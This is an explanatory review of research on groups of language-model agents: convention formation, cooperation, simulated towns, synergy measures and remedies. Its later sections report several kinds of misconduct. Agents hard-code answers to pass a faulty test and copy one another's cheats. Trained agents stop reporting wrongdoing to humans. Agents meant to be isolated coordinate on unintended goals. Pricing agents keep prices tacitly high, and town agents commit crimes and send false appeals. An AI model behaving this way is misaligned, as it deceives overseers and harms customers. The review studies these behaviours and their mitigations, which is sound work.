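where m is the share of agents supporting the letter minus the share supporting the other one. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports k, so m is 0.2.

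| Majority force β | Chance that the next agent chooses k |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3.75 | 82% |

When β is above 1, a small majority attracts more than its share of new choices and grows. Full agreement is harder to reach because, even if everyone supports k, the next agent chooses z with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents averages fewer than one such choice per round only if β is above about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

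For most models, the majority force β also falls as groups grow. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 70B can reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. The evidence at that size is thin, since the timing results for GPT-4 Turbo include only one run with 1,000 agents.

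Researchers disagree about why β falls. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to the difficulty of judging proportions in a long list, not to anything social. De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation and found no major differences between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks. But a model that counts correctly when asked to can still misjudge a list when asked for an opinion. If the list is the problem, giving agents the totals should allow much larger groups to agree.

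De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show that "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The experiment had no right answer, so following the majority did no harm. In a real decision the majority can be wrong, and agents that follow it would spread its mistake.

### Strategies passed between generations

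Agreement is easier when nobody has to give anything up. Vallinder and Hughes studied whether generosity, which does require giving something up, can spread from one generation of agents to the next in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*.

In one simulation, agents play a game in which gifts double in value, so generosity makes the group richer but leaves the donor with less. Donors see information about the recipient's past behavior, which gives agents a reason to protect their reputations. The higher-scoring half of each generation survives and passes advice to the newcomers.

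Recipients in the last round have an advantage because they don't have to repay the gift. The researchers therefore ran the game twice in each generation, so that every agent was a final recipient once, and selected survivors by average score.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also pay to punish others, only the Claude populations used punishment to earn more. Results also varied between runs of the same model, perhaps because a few generous or selfish strategies in the first generation influenced later generations.

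Some of the changes could still be due to drift from rewriting the advice rather than to selection. The models are also more than two years old. Tewolde and colleagues' population test used newer models, including GPT-5.2, but it changed how common each model was instead of passing on written strategies.

### Five towns, five outcomes

Models differed far more in Emergence World. Akkil and colleagues ran four towns that each held ten copies of a single model, and a fifth that held a mix of models. The roles, rules and starting resources were the same in all five. Agents lose energy over time and die if it reaches zero. They recharge by spending credits, which they can earn by presenting their achievements to the others for a vote. Agents can also pass laws with 70% support. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but nobody enforces them.

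The crime counts for Grok, Gemini and GPT-5-mini come from Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, including threats | The most of any town |

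The Grok agents all died within four days. GPT-5-mini's agents were peaceful but died within a week because they did too little to survive.

Angelo (2026) reported the outcome in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, under a headline that called Claude the safest. The study's design doesn't support ranking the models, and Akkil and colleagues say they don't intend to rank them.

The biggest problem is that the prompts invited violence as well as forbidding it. Every agent had a need for "influence", which it could restore by writing good blog posts or by asserting "social dominance" through actions such as punching and intimidation. The next sentence said that violence was criminal. The town's "conflict mediator" had to manufacture conflict, and the suggested methods included physical confrontation. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can". In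 the Grok town, the violence began when the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator, who hit back at once.

A model that commits crimes here may be playing its role more thoroughly than one that doesn't. It's useful to know how a model handles such conflicting instructions, but that doesn't show how violent it would be in a town without them. Running the towns again without the invitations would help to separate the two.

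The models weren't evenly matched either. Akkil and colleagues mostly used cheaper versions to limit costs, but Claude Sonnet is a mid-range model. Grok also ran without step-by-step reasoning.

Each row of the table also describes a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the overall pattern was consistent, but they don't report how much the numbers varied. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the simulation with only Grok agents and found large differences between runs with identical rules. In one of their studies, a single agent committed 86% to 100% of the crimes.

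The Claude town's stability also looks less impressive given that 98% of votes were in favour, which counts as rubber-stamping on the researchers' own scale. The town also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 messages from agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits. But one false appeal sent to five neighbours counts as five messages, and the Claude agents had the full 15 days to send them. The Grok agents sent four such messages in their much shorter lives.

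After observing the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues proposed *normative drift*, the idea that agents take on the behaviour of those around them. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents went from no violations to three, all by one agent that threatened and robbed a neighbour who had burned down its home twice. Those violations look more like retaliation than like adopting a new norm.

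Another weakness of the Grok comparison is that Grok filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, where a Gemini agent was the conflict mediator. Some of the drop could therefore come from the change of roles. Rotating the models through all the roles over several runs would remove this problem. A second series of towns began in June 2026 and adds Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, but Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026) reports that the roles are unchanged.

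### Group structure, or agents that react alike?

When ten agents all turn violent, they may be influencing one another, or they may be copies of one model reacting independently to the same prompt. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a way to tell such cases apart and tests it on a guessing game.

Ten agents each name a whole number, and the total has to equal a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and hear only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 100 and everyone says 15, the total of 150 is too high. If everyone then drops to 5, the total of 50 is too low. Agents that react alike can keep overshooting forever. The group does better if some agents keep their number while others adjust theirs.

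One of Riedl's tests asks how well the group's current state predicts its next one, and subtracts what each agent's behaviour predicts by itself:

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

V is the state of the group, Xₖ is the behaviour of agent k, and I is the amount of information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. If two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and what happens next depends only on whether their choices match, then neither choice alone helps predict the result, but the two together predict it perfectly. This is called *synergy*, and here S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If both agents instead copy the same signal, and that signal determines what happens next, then either agent's choice is enough to predict the result, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

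Overlap between agents can hide real synergy in this score, so Riedl also measures synergy in pairs of agents. The scores must be higher than those from scrambled versions of the same data. One kind of scrambling mixes up which agent made which guess. If the score stays the same, the agents have no lasting roles. The other kind shifts each agent's guesses in time, which preserves its individual habits but breaks its coordination with the other agents.

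Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first gave agents plain instructions, the second added personas, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do. Synergy was above the scrambled baseline in all three conditions. Personas gave the agents more distinct and lasting roles, and the instruction to think about others made those roles even more distinct. The joint behaviour of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when agents had that instruction.

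The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. On the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups showed a significant result at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling hundreds of groups. The instruction also didn't significantly raise the success rate. Groups did better when they combined synergy (different roles) with overlap (a common direction), but this is a correlation within one game. Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept overshooting, while Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do.

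The method is still valuable because it can give a negative answer. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should run such tests before they describe a team as more than the sum of its parts. Interaction can also matter without synergy. For example, once a population has agreed on a name, its agents all behave alike and have no complementary roles, but they agreed only because they interacted.

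### What can simulations say about people?

These experiments are mainly evidence about models. Ashery and colleagues don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people, and *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes such tests as a way to study the models directly "rather than simulating human behavior".

Comparisons between models and people are most useful when both have played the same game. People also form conventions in the naming game, and a committed minority of about 25% can overturn them. That falls within the models' range of 2% to 67%, but the range is so wide that the match shows little. In the guessing game, larger groups of both people and models do worse, and human groups succeed by developing specialised roles. Even a close match wouldn't show that the causes are the same, because models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave.

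De Marzo and colleagues compare their critical group sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain around 200 relationships. The comparison is weak because keeping up a friendship takes time, memory and trust, while the agents only read a list of letters. Emergence World has no human counterpart, so its towns can't show how people would govern themselves under the same rules.

Simulations can still suggest hypotheses to test on people. For example, the bias towards M suggests that human players might also lean towards one letter after certain histories, which would be easy to check. Such biases might cancel out in a human group, because its members don't all share them. In a population built from one model, every agent has the same bias and the group amplifies it. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to people but a realistic one for AI systems, since companies often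 run many copies of one model.

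## What unwanted behaviour appears in groups of agents?

Agents that copy one another can agree on a name, but they can also spread behaviour that their instructions forbid. Researchers have studied this, as well as teams that hide wrongdoing from outsiders and sellers that keep prices high when they should be competing.

### Cheating that spreads

*Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total to study how it spreads between them. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong. For example, a test might expect an addition function to return 5 for the inputs 2 and 2. Correct code fails this test, but an agent can cheat by returning 5 for those inputs only. The instructions forbade such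 cheats and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In live teams, 94% of agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

These figures don't isolate the teammate's influence. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents working on them will both see more cheating and be more inclined to cheat. Vaid therefore planted records containing cheats and changed one feature at a time. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

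| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat had a large effect on all three models. But GPT-5.6 Luna often cheated without one, probably because of a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence also explains why a third of the agents in new teams cheated before they had seen anyone's work.

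All 84 agents cheated when the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 still cheated when it presented the same code as the agent's own earlier attempt. Much of the "contagion" is therefore agents reusing an example that worked.

Vaid suggests that agents copy the cheat because its acceptance acts as permission and because it gives them a method when honest code can't pass. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The drop shows that approval matters, but most agents still copied the cheat without it, which supports the second explanation.

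Behaviour also varies by model. In 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed findings are about that model.

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, perhaps because they saw honest code failing. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

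When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The models' weights never changed, so the habit of cheating mostly disappeared once the context was removed.

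The website tbreak describes a less controlled case, in which a group of research agents had solved 37 problems honestly before one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and the group got through the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents checked the fake proofs, warned others or complained, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

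### Refusing to do harm, but not reporting it

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated and worked together on unintended goals. However, the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks the agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found one another.

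General Reasoning drew on this incident to test Avalon-M1-Mini, the model it had trained on a team's reward. It ran three scenarios at ten points in training, 30 times each. In one, the agents could take control from a human committee. In another, they were engineers who had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack.

No agent took control or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign at every point in training. But *Avalon-M1* reports large changes in how often agents told a human. The first and third rows of the table count runs in which at least one agent told a human, and the second counts individual engineers.

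| Scenario | Report to | Update 50 | Lowest point | Update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | An independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Doctored safety report | The regulator | 68% | 36% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | The evaluation team | 77% | 0% | 0% |

Reporting fell early and stayed low in the first and third scenarios. In the second, it returned to 68% by update 190 before falling again. The difference there between updates 50 and 200 isn't statistically significant.

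The agents still noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of runs up to update 180, although reports had almost disappeared by then. That share fell to 70% by update 200.

General Reasoning calls this pattern "organisational insularity". It hypothesises that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the team, but says the experiments don't isolate the cause. This explanation doesn't easily account for the recovery in the second scenario, because outside reports still earned nothing when the recovery began.

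It's also unclear whether the agents were being loyal to their group. They may have learned to stick to the task, which a model trained alone could learn too. *Avalon-M1* cites earlier work in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when tasks were more complex or offered alternatives to reporting. Running the same scenarios with one agent instead of a group would show whether having teammates matters.

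### High prices without an agreement

Two sellers can keep prices high without ever agreeing to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which each unit costs a seller 1 and the cheaper seller attracts more of the customers. If the game lasted one round, the only stable price would be about 1.47, the *competitive price*. A monopolist that controlled both sellers would charge about 1.93. Their demand formula gives these profits per round:

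| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

If both sellers charge 1.93, a seller that cuts its price to 1.66 earns about 7 more in that round. If its rival then charges 1.47 from the next round on, its best response is to charge 1.47 too, and it earns about 11 less per round than before the cut. A seller that expects this response will keep its price at 1.93. The same reasoning makes cooperation the best reply to tit for tat, but here cooperation means higher prices for customers.

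Fish and colleagues had two language-model agents set prices for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and their own sales but couldn't send messages, and nothing in the prompt suggested cooperating. Prices still rose above the competitive level, and with one wording of the prompt, profits came close to a monopolist's. The main result also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

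To test what caused the high prices, the researchers rewound some games and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price, so such notes are part of the cause, though perhaps not all of it.

The information that agents receive also affects their prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms end up charging close to cost in this market. Language-model agents that saw the full history, including their rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits moved their prices towards cost.

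The two kinds of agent differed in other ways, so Bichler and colleagues changed the features one at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, although results varied widely between runs. This fits the price-war explanation, since an agent that can't see a rival's price cut can't easily punish it. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law.

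Most of these experiments pair identical agents, but real competitors differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether prices stay high when the agents differ. They used an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far prices were above the competitive level.

| Sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5-mini |
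|---|---|---|
| Two that value future profits | +22% | +57% |
| One that values future profits, one that doesn't | +10% | +36% |
| Two, but only one sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Three that value future profits | +36% | not tested |
| Four | +11% | not tested |
| Five | +3% | not tested |

High prices look fragile with the DeepSeek model. With GPT-5-mini, differences between the sellers lowered prices but still left them at least 36% above the competitive level. Prices also stayed high when a 14-billion-parameter model competed with the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model learned to follow the larger one's prices, which settled 21% above the competitive level.

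### Which remedies worked?

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but mainly when the warnings came early. When Vaid showed agents a cheat without a label, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

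An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheating code in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests deleting rejected cheats from the record but didn't test this.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies for high prices using DeepSeek-V3.1. On the scale below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The results are for the prompt that produced the highest prices, with seven runs per remedy.

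| Remedy | Average price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
| Penalty taken from profits | 0.08 |
| A third seller that sets random prices | −0.37 |

The penalty grew with how far and how long prices stayed above the competitive level. It worked even though the agents saw only their reduced profits, never the penalty formula. In a simulation, the competitive price follows from the demand formula, but a real regulator would first have to estimate it. The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the other two, so some of the fall in prices came from ordinary competition.

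Changing the mix of sellers also lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. When a language model competed with Q-learning, an older trial-and-error algorithm, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid colluding. Prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, a much stronger effect than Garra's warning had. The model and the wording both differed, so it isn't clear which made the instruction more effective. A firm that profits from high prices has little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator may be unable to check whether it has.

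General Reasoning hasn't yet tested a remedy for the decline in reporting. It plans to try rewarding agents for outside reports, which would also help test its explanation. Those tests will need some scenarios in which nothing is wrong, because an agent rewarded for every report may learn to file false ones.
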